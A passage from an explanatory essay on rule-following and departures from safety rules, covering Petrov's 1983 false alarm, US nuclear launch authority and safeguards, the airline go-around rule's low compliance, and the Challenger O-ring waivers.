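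PIR Center's account has weaknesses too. It is hostile to the Western coverage, which it calls propaganda, and it relies heavily on letters from a retired general, Vasily Lata. But it points out real inconsistencies in Petrov's interviews. In some, he said his orders forbade him to use information from the soldiers watching the monitors, and in others he said their failure to confirm the launches helped him decide. The story also became public only in 1993, ten years after the event. He probably reported the alarm, as he had to, and added a judgement that his orders may not have required.

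His reasons were sensible but not conclusive. His training had taught him that an American attack would involve hundreds of missiles, so five seemed too few. Ground radars also showed nothing, but they could detect missiles only after the missiles rose above the horizon, which takes time. If the radars had only a 10% chance of detecting a real attack by then, their failure to detect one would lower the chance of an attack in the invented example only from about 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 1,100.

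It was also a tense year. Soviet fighters had shot down a South Korean airliner a few weeks earlier, and the United States was preparing to deploy new missiles in Europe (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000, *False alarm, nuclear danger*). If an officer puts the chance of an attack on a given day at 1 in 1,000 instead of 1 in a million, a single warning from the hypothetical sensor raises it to about 1 in 2, which happens to be the figure Petrov gave.

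### Did disobedience prevent a war?

The other alarms offer little support for the lesson people often draw from Petrov's story, that the world survived because someone refused to follow the rules. In 1979 officers took the protective steps and called them off when the satellites did not confirm the attack. The system was designed to compare different kinds of sensor. In June 1980 the crews went to their aircraft because the duty officer obeyed a badly written trigger, and nobody had to disobey to prevent a launch. Podvig argues that even in 1983 the Soviet leadership would have launched only after nuclear weapons had exploded on Soviet soil, but the BBC describes immediate retaliation as the protocol.

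We also hear mostly about departures that turned out well. Neither country has ever faced a real nuclear missile attack, so no officer could have dismissed one by mistake. An officer who called every warning false would have been right every time so far. Petrov reached the right answer under great pressure, but we cannot tell from these cases how often officers who trust their instincts would miss a real attack.

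Following the checklist could also do harm. Podvig argues that in 1980 the officers followed it over what they could see for themselves, and that including an option for not trusting the equipment might have helped. Hart and Goldwater doubted that a checklist could cover every scenario, but they thought one was essential under the pressure of a real attack.

The Pentagon responded by rewriting the condition for acting on a warning. The Joint Chiefs twice sent out new procedures in June 1980, according to the Pacific Command's history for that year, which the National Security Archive has published. Forces were not to move in response to computer-generated warnings unless data directly from the sensors confirmed the threat. Strategic Air Command's duty officer was also told to compare NORAD's warnings with the sensor data before alerting the crews.

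A rule like this prevents false alarms but leads to more misses. Missiles from submarines could arrive within minutes and destroy many of the ground-based sensors, so an officer who waits for confirmation might wait too long. The new instruction to Strategic Air Command applied only "under most conditions", and Hart and Goldwater do not say what the other conditions were.

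## Who may act, and the locks on acting

An American missile crew may launch only on the president's order, however sure its officers are that the country is under attack. A rule that makes one person's action depend on someone else lets people stop a mistake, but it also lets them block a correct order.

Feaver (2017), in *On the Authority to Order the Use of Nuclear Weapons*, described this problem to the US Senate as the "always/never dilemma". Nuclear forces must always be able to carry out a proper order, even after a devastating attack, because an enemy who doubted this would have a reason to strike first. They must never launch without such an order, because a single detonation could lead to a much larger war. A safeguard for one requirement can weaken the other. For example, a president who authorises lower commanders in advance to use nuclear weapons makes it harder for an enemy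 to disable the arsenal with a surprise attack, but makes it more likely that a confused officer will use one in the middle of a battle.

### Two officers instead of one

The Air Force puts two officers in each launch control centre for its Minuteman missiles. According to Wiese's *The myth of the big red button*, an Air Force article for the public, the two must perform the last step together to send one "launch vote" to the missile, and a launch requires votes from two separate crews.

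Suppose, with invented figures, that an officer would launch without a valid order with probability 0.001, and would fail to carry out a valid order with probability 0.01. If two officers err independently and both must act, then

chance of a wrongful launch = 0.001 × 0.001 = 0.000001

chance that a valid order fails = 1 − (0.99 × 0.99) ≈ 0.02

The second officer makes a wrongful launch a thousand times less likely and roughly doubles the chance that a valid order fails. The table compares this with other arrangements.

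| Who must act | Chance of a wrongful launch | Chance that a valid order fails |
|---|---|---|
| One officer | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 |
| Either of two officers | about 1 in 500 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Both of two officers | 1 in 1,000,000 | about 1 in 50 |
| Any two of five two-officer crews | about 1 in 100 billion | about 1 in 1.3 million |

Requiring a second officer is worthwhile partly because there are far more opportunities to launch wrongly than to fail to launch when ordered. An officer could act wrongly on any day of duty, but no president has ever ordered a nuclear missile launch in war. If each officer has a 0.001 chance of acting wrongly in a year, 100 officers who could each launch alone would produce a wrongful launch about once in ten years. Fifty pairs would produce one about once in 20,000 years. Adding the second officer might reduce how often a crew obeys from 99% to 98%, but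 that difference is unlikely to reassure an enemy deciding whether to attack.

The arrangement in the last row seems to avoid the dilemma altogether, since other crews can replace one that fails, but a single rogue crew still cannot launch. The real system has some of this redundancy. Wiese explains that several crews together can override one that tries to block an authorised launch. With enough people, a designer can make authorised launches more reliable and unauthorised ones less likely, at the cost of more salaries.

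But the figures in that row depend on ten people making their mistakes independently, and a convincing forged order would deceive all ten. Even with two officers, the chance of a wrongful launch rises from 1 in a million to about 1 in 91,000 if 1% of each officer's wrongful acts come from a cause that affects both, and to about 1 in 10,000 if 10% do.

Missile officers do sometimes break rules together. NTI's *Cheating, Drugs, and the Nuclear Codes* recounts that in 2014, Air Force investigators looking into drug use found that 34 officers had been cheating on their monthly certification exams, and that the Air Force eventually decertified 92. Cheating on an exam is very different from launching a missile, but the 34 cases were probably connected.

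The government has real estimates for one of the two probabilities. *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01* (Hayes, 2026) examines an instruction from US Strategic Command, which now directs the American nuclear forces. The instruction requires the armed services to estimate how likely crews are to receive a valid order and carry it out in time. The estimates are secret. Commanders can measure this probability by sending practice orders and counting the correct responses, but no drill can show how many officers would launch without an order. An organisation that measures "always" every year but cannot measure "never" may come to favour "always".

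### From the president to the crew

Published accounts describe the path of a launch order only in outline. According to the Congressional Research Service, if warning systems detected an attack, the president would first confer with the defence secretary, the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and other military leaders. He would choose from prepared plans, or ask for another if there was time, and identify himself with codes that he reportedly carries on a card. His order would go to the Pentagon and Strategic Command, and from there to the crews. Missiles from Russia could arrive in about 30 minutes, and some analysts think the president would have less than ten minutes to decide.

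Both crew members must check that a launch order is genuine before they act on it. The U.S. Air Force's *Safety Rules for the Intercontinental Ballistic Missile Weapon Systems* (1996) let a commander deviate from specific rules in an emergency, except the rule that nobody may use a nuclear weapon before receiving and authenticating a launch order. If a crew sees signs of a launch command but has no valid order, it must try to block the command at once.

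A *permissive action link* is a lock that the people holding the weapon cannot open by themselves. War on the Rocks, a defence publication, describes it as a code that someone must enter correctly before the warhead arms. Two officers who conspire can defeat the two-person rule, but they still cannot open the lock if neither has the code. The lock can also stop a valid order from being carried out. In the invented example, if the code fails to reach the crew once in a hundred times, the chance that a valid order fails rises from about 2% to about 3%.

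### A lock set to zeros

Robert McNamara, defence secretary under Presidents Kennedy and Johnson, believed that the Minuteman missiles had such locks and that they were essential to central control. In January 2004 he said so to Bruce Blair, a Minuteman launch officer in the early 1970s. Blair (2004) recounts in *Keeping Presidents in the Nuclear Dark* that he told McNamara the locks were there but everyone knew the combination. Strategic Air Command had set them all to 00000000, and launch crews had to check that nobody had accidentally dialled in any other digit. McNamara said he was "absolutely shocked and outraged" and asked who had authorised it.

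According to Blair, the command worried less about an unauthorised launch than about a lock delaying a launch in wartime. If he is right, the command followed the instruction to install locks but defeated its purpose. This is a *workaround*, an undeclared departure from a rule that formally remains in place. Feaver calls the general pattern the "paradox of control". The more tightly senior leaders restrict their subordinates, even at the risk of leaving them unable to do their jobs, the more reason the subordinates have to find a way round the restriction, and the leaders may never learn of it.

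The Air Force disputes the story. In reply to the House Armed Services Committee, it said that eight zeros had "never been used to enable" a Minuteman missile, according to Nextgov's *Pentagon Insists Nuclear Missile Launch Code Was Never '00000000'* (2014). Enabling a missile unlocks it so that it will accept a launch command. According to Commonplace Facts (2020), a history blog, the reply also described a procedure in which crews do not keep the codes in their control centres.

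In a paper for Princeton University, Blair (2015) set the Air Force's own documents against this denial.

| Document | What it shows | What stays unproven |
|---|---|---|
| Crew manual, 1973 version | The code switches normally stood at 00000000. The launch checklist had a step for turning the enable switch and none for entering a code. | Whether the zeros were the code itself |
| Crew manual, 1978 version | The switches normally stood at a different setting, and crews had to enter an unlock code before turning the enable switch. | Why the procedure changed |
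| Strategic Air Command's history of 1977, since declassified | The enable code had been inside the launch control centre. After the change it would arrive only with the launch order. | What the earlier code was |
| Air Force reply to Congress, 2014 | The Air Force denies that eight zeros ever enabled a Minuteman. | Whether crews before 1977 needed a code from outside |

The documents strongly support the more important half of Blair's claim, that before 1977 a crew could unlock its missiles without receiving anything from higher authority, so the lock did not do what McNamara thought it did. The documents are weaker evidence about the zeros. In the 1973 manual, turning the enable switch makes a "secure code" available to another panel. Perhaps the equipment held some other code, and the zeros were only the setting that released it. The denial would then be literally true, but crews could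 still have unlocked the missiles without higher authority. This is conjecture, and Blair, who served on a missile crew, says the missiles would not have accepted a launch command without the zeros.

Blair also does not quote any document in which the command decides to use zeros or explains why. His view of its motives fits his conclusion about the wider history, in a review of a book by the journalist Eric Schlosser, that the perceived need for weapons to be readily usable had overridden concern for their safety (Blair, 2014). Even with a known code, one officer could not launch alone, because the crew still had to turn their keys.

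That second safeguard may have been weaker than it looked. In 2004 Blair described pressing the Air Force for years about the risk of terrorists seizing a control centre, and noted that the Air Force activated the locks in 1977. The command's historians gave a different reason, writing that the new equipment was meant to prevent an unauthorised launch "while one crewmember slept". According to Blair, the command wanted to save money by employing fewer crews, which meant more frequent shifts, so it decided to let officers nap on duty and needed a real lock to make up for relaxing the two-person rule. He says crews had been sleeping on duty all along, against the rules, and that the Air Force had ignored it. If so, before 1977 the missiles were sometimes protected by only one waking officer and a lock whose combination everyone knew.

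By 1996 the written rules included the exception. One crew member at a time could sleep, but both had to be awake at certain times, such as when the blast door was open or someone had reason to doubt the seals on sensitive equipment.

### Nobody has to agree with the president

All these safeguards apply only to people below the president. He needs nobody's agreement to order a launch, according to the Congressional Research Service, and neither the military nor Congress can overrule him. The crews check whether an order is genuine but not whether it is wise, so a genuine but mistaken order is a shared cause that could lead every crew to act wrongly at once.

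The historian Alex Wellerstein asks on Restricted Data, his blog about nuclear secrecy, why two senior politicians don't have to sign off on a president's order to use nuclear weapons. The usual answer is speed. Michael Hayden, a former CIA director, said the system was not designed "to debate the decision". Speed is a good reason when enemy missiles are already on their way, but a much weaker one when a president is thinking of using nuclear weapons first.

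Genuine orders are still subject to one check, for legality. Kehler (2017), in *Statement of General C. Robert Kehler*, told the Senate that members of the military must follow legal orders and must question, and ultimately refuse, illegal ones. Kehler, a former commander of Strategic Command, thought senior leaders should settle any legal doubts before an order reached the crews. The Congressional Research Service expects such doubts to lead to consultation and a changed order more often than to a refusal. The duty to refuse does not cover orders that are legal but very unwise.

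In the 1970s, the Air Force removed Major Harold Hering, who was training as a missile launch officer, after he asked how he could be sure that a launch order came from a sane president. Restricted Data calls this a "dangerous question".

### Schlesinger's instruction, 1974

In July 1974, shortly before Richard Nixon resigned over the Watergate scandal, Defense Secretary James Schlesinger met General George Brown, the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs. According to Schlesinger's later account, which Taylor quotes in an article for the Warfare History Network, he told Brown that every White House order had to come directly and immediately to the Defense Secretary, and that nobody was to take any extraordinary measures.

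The evidence that he did something of the kind is fairly good. According to TIME, the *New York Times* reported within weeks of the resignation that the Pentagon had kept a "tight rein", and an official Department of Defense history credits Schlesinger with ensuring that Nixon gave the military no improper orders. The evidence that he needed to is much weaker. History News Network found no evidence, apart from Schlesinger's own remarks, that Nixon or his staff considered using the military to stay in power.

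In the journalist Seymour Hersh's account, as TIME summarises it, the fear was that Nixon might call troops to Washington, though people often retell the story as one about nuclear weapons. Read literally, "every order" includes an order to launch, but it is doubtful that the instruction would have stopped one, because a launch order may not have to pass through the defence secretary. Blair insisted to Restricted Data that the secretary was completely dispensable. Brown's comments suggest that the instruction changed little even for troops, since he said their orders already normally went through a Pentagon command centre.

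A president can set nuclear procedures openly and in writing. The Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note* records that on the day Gerald Ford took office, he sent Schlesinger a memorandum putting into effect instructions for using nuclear weapons in a national emergency. These procedures dated from Eisenhower's presidency. In his own instruction, by contrast, Schlesinger was a subordinate restricting his superior.

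### Milley's meeting, 2021

On 8 January 2021, two days after rioters attacked the US Capitol, House Speaker Nancy Pelosi called General Mark Milley, then Chairman of the Joint Chiefs, to ask about President Trump's ability to launch nuclear weapons. Milley afterwards met senior officers to review the launch procedures. According to PolitiFact's summary of a *Washington Post* report, Bob Woodward and Robert Costa wrote in their book *Peril* that he told the officers that only the president could give the order, but that he, Milley, also had to be involved. They described what he needed to do as "pulling a Schlesinger", as quoted in the magazine Coffee or Die.

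In *General Milley's 8 January phone call with Speaker Pelosi*, Milley (2021) gave Congress a milder account of the meeting, calling it a refresher on procedures that his staff practised daily. He informed the acting defence secretary of Pelosi's call. He wrote that he was outside the chain of command, but that a presidential directive put him in the "chain of communication". The procedures required a "decision conference" to authenticate the president's order, fully inform the president and discuss whether the order was legal and proportionate. In his Senate testimony, *Statement of General Mark A. Milley* (2021), he denied trying to change the process or insert himself into the chain of command.

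The two versions differ less than the argument about them suggests. In both, Milley reminds officers that he has a role but does not tell them to refuse an order. Whether he was claiming new authority depends largely on what "involved" means. If the officers only had to bring him into the conference, he was restating an existing rule, but if they had to wait for his consent, he was giving himself a veto that no president had granted him.

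Milley's memorandum does not cover what the officers should do if the president gives an order and Milley does not answer his phone, and the procedures he cites are all classified. Since the president needs nobody's agreement, the people on the conference cannot veto an order, but outsiders can't tell whether an order given without a conference is valid.

### Protecting lawful command or subverting it

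Defenders of these interventions argue that officials sometimes have to check a president. The Daily Beast's *The Most Patriotic Act of Treason in American History* calls Schlesinger's intervention a "loyal act of disloyalty". A narrower defence suits Milley better. A president's authority includes the procedures he has approved, so an officer who insists on them protects that authority from forged, confused or illegal orders. Feaver made a related point at the 2017 hearing, saying that a president would need many people's cooperation to carry out a strike and that their questions would slow it down (quoted in The Washington Times, 2017).

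Critics saw an unelected officer taking power from an elected president. Senator Marco Rubio called for Milley's dismissal, and The Washington Times (2021) reported that some Republicans accused him of trying to circumvent civilian leaders through his calls to his Chinese counterpart. Schauer's argument about authority supports their concern, because even someone who judges a president's fitness correctly may have no right to act on that judgement. A worse official could also use an informal veto against a better president. Such a veto could also weaken the "always" half in a way nobody has tested, because crews and duty officers would be following a procedure they had never practised. Kehler warned that conflicting signals could cause confusion or paralysis at a critical moment.

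If Milley asked only for the conference that he says the rules require, the evidence does not fit the charge of subversion well. Schlesinger is harder to defend on that ground because he described a new instruction rather than a reminder of an existing one, though it may have had little practical effect.

A formal second signature would avoid some of these problems, since officers could rehearse it and the president would know about it. Feaver mentions proposals to require certification by other cabinet members for some launch orders, or consultation with Congress in specified cases. He warns that they raise constitutional questions and that any fix may have unintended effects. Several bills introduced in Congress in 2025 would restrict the first use of nuclear weapons. Requiring the extra step only for first use would not slow the response to an attack. Even those who question sole authority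 agree that a president under nuclear attack would have no time to seek approval.

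## Why a clear safety rule goes unfollowed: the airline go-around

Nobody knows how reliably missile crews would follow their launch rules in a war, because they have never had to. Airline pilots have a safety rule that also demands a quick decision with lives at stake, but it applies often enough for researchers to measure how often pilots follow it. If an aircraft is not set up to land by a certain height, the crew must abandon the landing and climb away, which is called a *go-around*, and then they usually try again. The rule is very clear, but crews break it roughly 97 out of every 100 times it requires a go-around.

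### What the rule requires

Flight Safety Foundation, a non-profit organisation, published a model version of the rule in 2000. Blajev and Curtis (2017), in *Go-Around Decision-Making and Execution Project*, reprint it in their final report to the Foundation. An approach is *stable* only if it meets all the criteria, of which these are the main ones:

| What the crew checks | Limit |
|---|---|
| Flight path | On the correct path, needing only small changes to stay there |
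| Speed | Between the reference landing speed and 20 knots above it |
| Configuration | Correct for landing, including wheels and flaps |
| Descent | No faster than 1,000 feet a minute |
| Engine power | Right for the configuration, and not below the approach minimum |
| Preparation | All briefings and checklists complete |

In cloud or poor visibility, the aircraft must be stable by 1,000 feet above the airport. In clear weather it must be stable by 500 feet, which at a normal rate of descent is about 43 seconds before touchdown. If the approach is unstable below that height, the crew must go around immediately.

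Airlines write their own versions, and the limits vary. The upper speed limit is typically 10 to 20 knots above the reference speed, according to Campbell, Zaal and colleagues in *Go-Around Criteria Refinement for Transport Category Aircraft*.

### Three go-arounds in a hundred

Flight Safety Foundation's *Foundation Releases Go-Around Execution and Decision-Making Project Final Report* (2017) gives the usual figures. About 4% of approaches are unstable, and about 3% of those end in a go-around. Out of 100,000 approaches, about 4,000 are unstable. Crews go around in about 120 of these and land in the other 3,880, against the rule.

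The 3% comes from older studies, not from the 2017 project. An earlier Flight Safety Foundation article credits Airbus and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) with similar results. Organisations that tracked compliance also reported rates of 3% to 5% to the project, off the record. A couple of airlines said theirs were close to 100%. Nobody seems to have checked those claims, but if they are true, crews can follow the rule as it stands.

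The count also depends on what an airline records. Most policies require a go-around when a single criterion is out of limits, but Blajev and Curtis found that many airlines' monitoring systems report an approach only when more than one criterion is out of limits. More than 4% of approaches may therefore violate the rule as written. Pilots can also reasonably wonder how much a single exceedance matters if their managers have chosen not to have it reported.

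### Why crews land anyway

To find out what crews were thinking, the Presage Group, a consultancy where Curtis worked, surveyed 2,340 pilots from around the world online. Two-thirds were captains, and the median pilot had about 10,000 flying hours. Each pilot described in detail the last time they had gone around or landed from an unstable approach. About half had done both in the previous five years, and for these pilots the researchers chose at random which event to ask about. This makes it less likely that the answers about go-arounds and landings differ only because more cautious pilots described the go-arounds.

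Among pilots who had both landed and gone around after an unstable approach, those describing a landing rated the instability 2.36 out of 6 on average for being risky or unmanageable, while those describing a go-around rated it 4.20. Crews who landed had also talked less. Across the whole survey, 56% of pilots who went around remembered someone prompting it, compared with 13% of those who landed. Pilots who landed were more likely to feel uncomfortable about challenging a colleague. Fatigue made no clear difference, and both groups rated company pressure to land as a weak influence.

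Blajev and Curtis conclude that the crews who landed were less aware of the danger. But there may have been less danger to notice, because the random choice was only about which memory a pilot described, and the remembered approaches differed:

| Condition during the approach | Pilots recalling a go-around | Pilots recalling a landing |
|---|---|---|
| Off the correct flight path | 70% | 49% |
| Poor view of the runway or its surroundings | 19% | 10% |
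| Wind shear (a sudden change of wind) | 20% | 13% |
| Water, ice or other contamination on the runway | 12% | 6% |

The landings therefore came from somewhat easier approaches, and some of the pilots who landed may have judged the risk correctly. However, many of them regretted landing. On average they leaned towards agreeing that they should not have made that decision (4.15 out of 6), while pilots who had gone around firmly disagreed (1.43). The pilots who landed had these doubts even though most of the landings ended normally, which makes it harder to explain the landings as sound professional judgement.

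### Do pilots think the limits are wrong?

The survey also asked pilots when they personally would go around. *Inspiring the Decision to Go Around* (Smith, Jameson and Curtis, 2013) reports that more than 80% saw no need to do so at 1,000 feet when the aircraft was 10 knots above the reference speed, which is within the Foundation's limit of 20 knots. For deviations from the flight path, 30% to 40% of pilots would accept more than the official limits allow at 1,000 feet, but only 10% would at 500 feet. Many pilots seem to accept the limits but think they apply too early.

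The written rule partly supports them. On a circling approach, where the aircraft manoeuvres visually to line up with a runway, the Foundation's criteria let it turn until it has descended to 300 feet above the airport. A pilot who knows this may doubt that being slightly out of line at 500 feet on a straight approach is dangerous.

Blajev and Curtis list unrealistic criteria among their main findings, but their figures show only mild discontent. Pilots who had done both rated their agreement with their company's policies at about 4.3 out of 6, whichever event they were describing. In the first simulator experiment by Campbell and colleagues, 34 of the 36 pilots said they were satisfied with their airline's criteria. So most pilots can approve of the rule in general and still not apply it to a particular approach, much as the drivers in the speeding experiment agreed that 57 mph was illegal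 but thought it deserved no ticket.

In some accidents, the crew knew what the rule required. Premium on Safety (2020) describes a captain who told investigators he had known at 500 feet that he was too fast and that procedure called for a go-around, but could not explain why he had landed. Aviation Week's *Checklist* covers another accident, in which the aircraft failed six of seven criteria and the pilot thought he could still save the landing. He tried to go around only after deploying the thrust reversers, which is too late.

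### What managers knew

Airline managers could have told crews that they were breaking the rule, but few knew accurately how often it happened. The second survey drew 880 visitors and produced 128 usable responses from managers who either influenced go-around policy or checked daily operations. Only 32% claimed to know the industry's compliance rate. Those who offered a figure put it at 20% on average, about seven times the actual rate. Their average estimate for their own airline was 34%, and when asked what its flight data showed, managers gave an average of 44%. Blajev and Curtis think these figures are implausible, though they accept that the sample might have come from unusually compliant airlines. In a Flight Safety Foundation article, Curtis described management as "disengaged from the issue".

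Crews heard little from their companies either. Fewer than half of the pilots who described an unstable landing said their company reprimanded people for it. Smith and colleagues found that companies usually gave neither clear criticism nor clear support afterwards. According to AIN's *Go-Arounds Are Normal and Expected Outcome* (2026), Britain's Civil Aviation Authority calls landing from an unstable approach insidious because a crew can mistake an uneventful landing for proof that the safety margin was adequate. Over many flights, landing becomes the normal response. This is a form of *drift*, the gradual movement of practice away from a written rule.

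### What full compliance would cost

A go-around has its own risks. The crew must add power, climb, retract the flaps and wheels and avoid other traffic, often unexpectedly and close to the ground. Short-haul pilots fly one only once or twice a year, and long-haul pilots once every two or three years. According to the summary of the 2017 findings, crews report that one go-around in ten has a potentially hazardous outcome, such as exceeding the aircraft's performance limits. At that rate, 120 go-arounds produce 12 such outcomes, and the 4,000 go-arounds that full compliance would require would produce about 400.

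That figure is probably too high. The detailed findings give the same proportion for go-around *reports*, and crews may be more likely to report a go-around that went badly. The project also examined flight data from more than 1,500 go-arounds. Single-aisle jets exceeded the maximum speed for their flaps in 2.4% of their go-arounds, and larger jets did so in 3.4%. At those rates, 4,000 go-arounds would include roughly 100 to 140 such cases, but this covers only one kind of problem, and none of these figures counts accidents.

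In the same data, crews went around for any reason about 290 times per 100,000 approaches. Full compliance with the rule would add 3,880, making go-arounds about 14 times as common. Pilots would get more practice, but air traffic controllers would have to fit thousands of extra aircraft back into the queue.

Landing from an unstable approach is dangerous too. IATA's *Examining Unstable Approaches Risk Mitigating Efforts* counts instability as a contributing factor in 26% of approach and landing accidents from 2016 to 2020. If 4% of approaches are unstable, the accident rate for unstable approaches relative to all others is roughly

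(0.26 / 0.04) ÷ (0.74 / 0.96) ≈ 8

Other estimates of that share vary widely. Kaya's *Exploring Unstable Approaches in Aviation Utilising Functional Resonance Analysis Method* cites 16% for 2012 to 2016, which makes an unstable approach about five times as risky as a stable one. AIN cites a historical figure of two-thirds from the Foundation, which makes it nearly 50 times as risky.

Blajev and Curtis estimate that going around could prevent 54% of all accidents. They seem to have multiplied two figures, the 65% of accidents that happen during approach and landing and the 83% of runway excursions (aircraft running off the runway) that going around could have prevented. But excursions made up only about 33% of accidents, so preventing 83% of them would prevent about 27% of all accidents. Elsewhere they cite an analysis that found going around could have prevented more than 80% of all approach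 and landing accidents, which would support the 54% estimate. Just over half of landing excursions followed approaches that were stable until the last moments, so a check at 500 feet would not have caught them.

### How much is the rule's fault?

These averages do not show whether a crew should go around from a particular approach. A crew flying slightly too fast above a long, dry runway breaks the same rule as one flying much too fast above a short, icy one. Suppose, with invented figures, that 400,000 of 10 million approaches are unstable. Of these, 40,000 are dangerous, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of an accident if the crew lands. The other 360,000 are mild, each with a 1 in a million chance. Each go-around, including the second landing, has a 1 in 100,000 chance of an accident.

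| What crews do when unstable | Expected accidents |
|---|---|
| Always land | 4.4 |
| Always go around | 4.0 |
| Go around from half of the dangerous approaches, and land from the rest | 2.6 |
| Go around only from the dangerous approaches | 0.8 |

In this example the rule is badly over-inclusive. Crews who always obey it are barely safer than crews who ignore it, and less safe than crews who use their own judgement and miss half of the dangerous approaches. But if a go-around were ten times safer, always going around would lead to only 0.4 accidents, and the strict rule would be as good as perfect judgement. Nobody has measured how the risks actually compare. Blajev and Curtis list this as future work, and their survey did not sort unstable approaches by how dangerous they were.

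The rule is probably partly to blame, at least when crews continue an approach after a slight deviation that occurs high up and is easy to correct. It is much harder to blame the rule for the aircraft that failed six criteria, or for managers who did not know how often their crews broke it by landing. Training crews to go around more safely would also strengthen the case for the strict rule.

### A mostly prescriptive rule

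Blajev and Curtis compare completely prescriptive policies, which apply one set of limits to every flight, with predominantly prescriptive ones, which let crews adjust some limits by a set process. In their example, a company requires a go-around if the aircraft has not touched down within seven seconds of crossing the start of the runway. The crew keeps that limit on a short, contaminated runway with a tailwind, but may extend it to ten seconds on a long, dry runway with a headwind, provided everyone agrees beforehand and the runway is longer than necessary by a set percentage. At about 250 feet a second, the extra three seconds allow the aircraft to touch down roughly 750 feet further along.

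The argument for this is that pilots are more likely to obey a limit that suits the conditions and uses their expertise. The crew also sets the limit during the briefing, often half an hour before landing, instead of in the last few seconds. Once they have agreed on ten seconds, that limit is as fixed as the original one. This answers part of Schauer's worry about officials who set rules aside whenever the rules look silly, because nobody makes an exception during the landing.

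However, crews have one more thing to remember, and an airline has to stop them from choosing ten seconds out of habit. Blajev and Curtis argue that the flexible version would improve compliance, but they did not test it against the fixed one.

### Moving the decision to 300 feet

Their main proposal separates checking whether an approach is stable from deciding whether to abandon it. It uses three heights, or *gates*:

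| Height | Model rule of 2000 | Proposal of 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 feet | Go around if unstable in cloud or poor visibility | Set wheels and flaps for landing |
| 500 feet | Go around if unstable in clear weather | Be fully stable |
| 300 feet | Wings level on a circling approach | Go around if unstable, in any weather |

A crew that misses either of the first two gates may continue only if it can still meet the next one. Although the proposal is more lenient in some ways, it cuts the permitted excess speed from 20 knots to 10. It also requires the monitoring pilot to report the aircraft's state aloud at every gate, even when all is well. If that pilot spoke up only about problems, silence could mean that the approach was stable, that a problem had gone unnoticed, or that a junior pilot was afraid to mention one.

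Blajev and Curtis chose 300 feet by considering an aircraft that is descending at 1,500 feet a minute, about twice the normal rate, with its engines idling. Under US rules, the engines may take up to eight seconds to deliver enough power for the required climb. In that time the aircraft would lose

(1,500 / 60) × 8 = 200 feet

which leaves 100 feet to spare. Two other methods give losses of about 100 and 64 feet.

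The FAA and NASA tested the idea in flight simulators. In the first two experiments, Campbell and colleagues started pilots too fast, too high or off to one side, and required them to land every time. When pilots started with such an error at a height of 500 or 300 feet, the touchdown point changed by at most about 100 feet along the runway and 2 feet sideways. When they started at 100 feet, the differences reached about 500 feet and 20 feet. The results support 300 feet as a height for deciding, but not a much lower one.

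Pilots had mixed opinions of the new criteria. Of the 24 who tried them in the third experiment, 14 found them acceptable, and as many thought them better than their airline's own criteria as did not. Pilots went around in 54% of runs in that experiment, but the simulators were a poor test of compliance because pilots had no passengers or timetable to worry about and knew that the study was about unstable approaches.

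The other proposals address crews and managers more directly. Automatic alerts would announce an unstable approach, so no one would have to challenge the captain. Honeywell's SmartLanding system, for example, gives warnings between 450 and 300 feet. Blajev and Curtis think such systems might be the most effective single change, but they give no before-and-after figures. They also want airlines to set compliance targets and to follow up every unstable landing without punishing the crew, so that pilots have less reason to hide what happened.

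### Has compliance improved?

A higher compliance rate would not by itself show that the new gates worked. Suppose that 3,000 of the 4,000 unstable approaches become stable by 300 feet. Under the 2017 proposal, only the other 1,000 would require a go-around. If crews still went around 120 times, all from those 1,000 approaches, compliance would rise from 3% to 12% even though no crew had acted differently. A fair test would be to count the aircraft that are still unstable at 300 feet and land anyway, as well as accidents during go-arounds.

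Blajev and Curtis wanted the industry to publish its compliance rate every year, but there appears to be no published industry-wide rate measured between 2020 and 2026. Aviation Week and Campbell et al. repeat the 3% figure without a new measurement. ALG JSAIT, a US safety team, found that 97% of approaches in the United States were stable, but that figure doesn't show what crews did in the unstable ones. In IATA's data, the share of approach and landing accidents that involved an unstable approach rose from 16% in 2012–2016 to 26% in 2016–2020, but that share can rise just because other accidents become rarer.

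The most recent evidence is discouraging, though it covers only Britain. In August 2026, AIN reported that Britain's Civil Aviation Authority saw a "concerning negative trend" in unstable approaches, based on mandatory incident reports and airlines' own safety data. This trend does not show that the redesign failed, because airlines have adopted different parts of it and some may have adopted none.

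## Waivers, emergency overrides and changed readings

Airlines keep the go-around rule in their manuals although crews mostly ignore it, and hardly anyone decided on this arrangement. Other departures from rules are more deliberate. In a *waiver*, someone with authority gives permission in advance not to apply a rule in a stated case. In an *override*, the person on the spot openly departs from the rule and justifies it afterwards. A workaround, such as the zeros on the Minuteman locks, is an undeclared departure. Officials can also keep a rule and claim to obey it while changing what one of its words means.

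| Route | Who decides | What record it leaves | What an outsider sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiver | Someone with authority, beforehand | A signed exception | A rule in force, with exceptions |
| Override | The person on the spot | A report or admission afterwards | An obvious breach |
| Workaround | The people doing the work, often without any clear decision | Usually none | Apparent compliance |
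| New reading | Whoever interprets the rule | A legal argument | A claim of full compliance |

An inspector who looks only for obvious breaches will find the overrides and may miss the rest.

### The O-ring waivers, 1985–86

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people aboard. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of its two solid rocket boosters. Two rubber O-rings sealed each joint, a primary ring and a secondary one as a backup. According to the Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident*, neither NASA nor Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, had expected hot gas to touch the rings at all. When it did, they came to accept more and more damage:

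| Flight | What engineers found afterwards | What NASA and Thiokol did |
|---|---|---|
| November 1981 | A primary ring had eroded by 0.053 inches | Left it out of the top-level review for the next flight |
| February 1984 | Primary rings had eroded in two joints | Accepted it, because they calculated a maximum of 0.090 inches and a ring with 0.095 inches of damage had sealed in a laboratory |
| January 1985 | Hot gas had passed primary rings, and heat had reached a secondary ring | Accepted the risk |
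| April 1985 | A primary ring in a nozzle joint had eroded by 0.171 inches and never sealed, and the secondary ring had eroded too | Imposed a launch constraint |

In 1980, Marshall Space Flight Center, the part of NASA in charge of the boosters, defined what a launch constraint was. It held up launches over a serious problem until engineers resolved the problem or had "sufficient rationale" to conclude that it would not occur on the flight in question. Lawrence Mulloy, Marshall's booster manager, imposed such a constraint in July 1985 and then waived it for every flight. Six shuttle flights took place under these waivers before Challenger's last launch, and five came back with heat damage or erosion in a nozzle joint.

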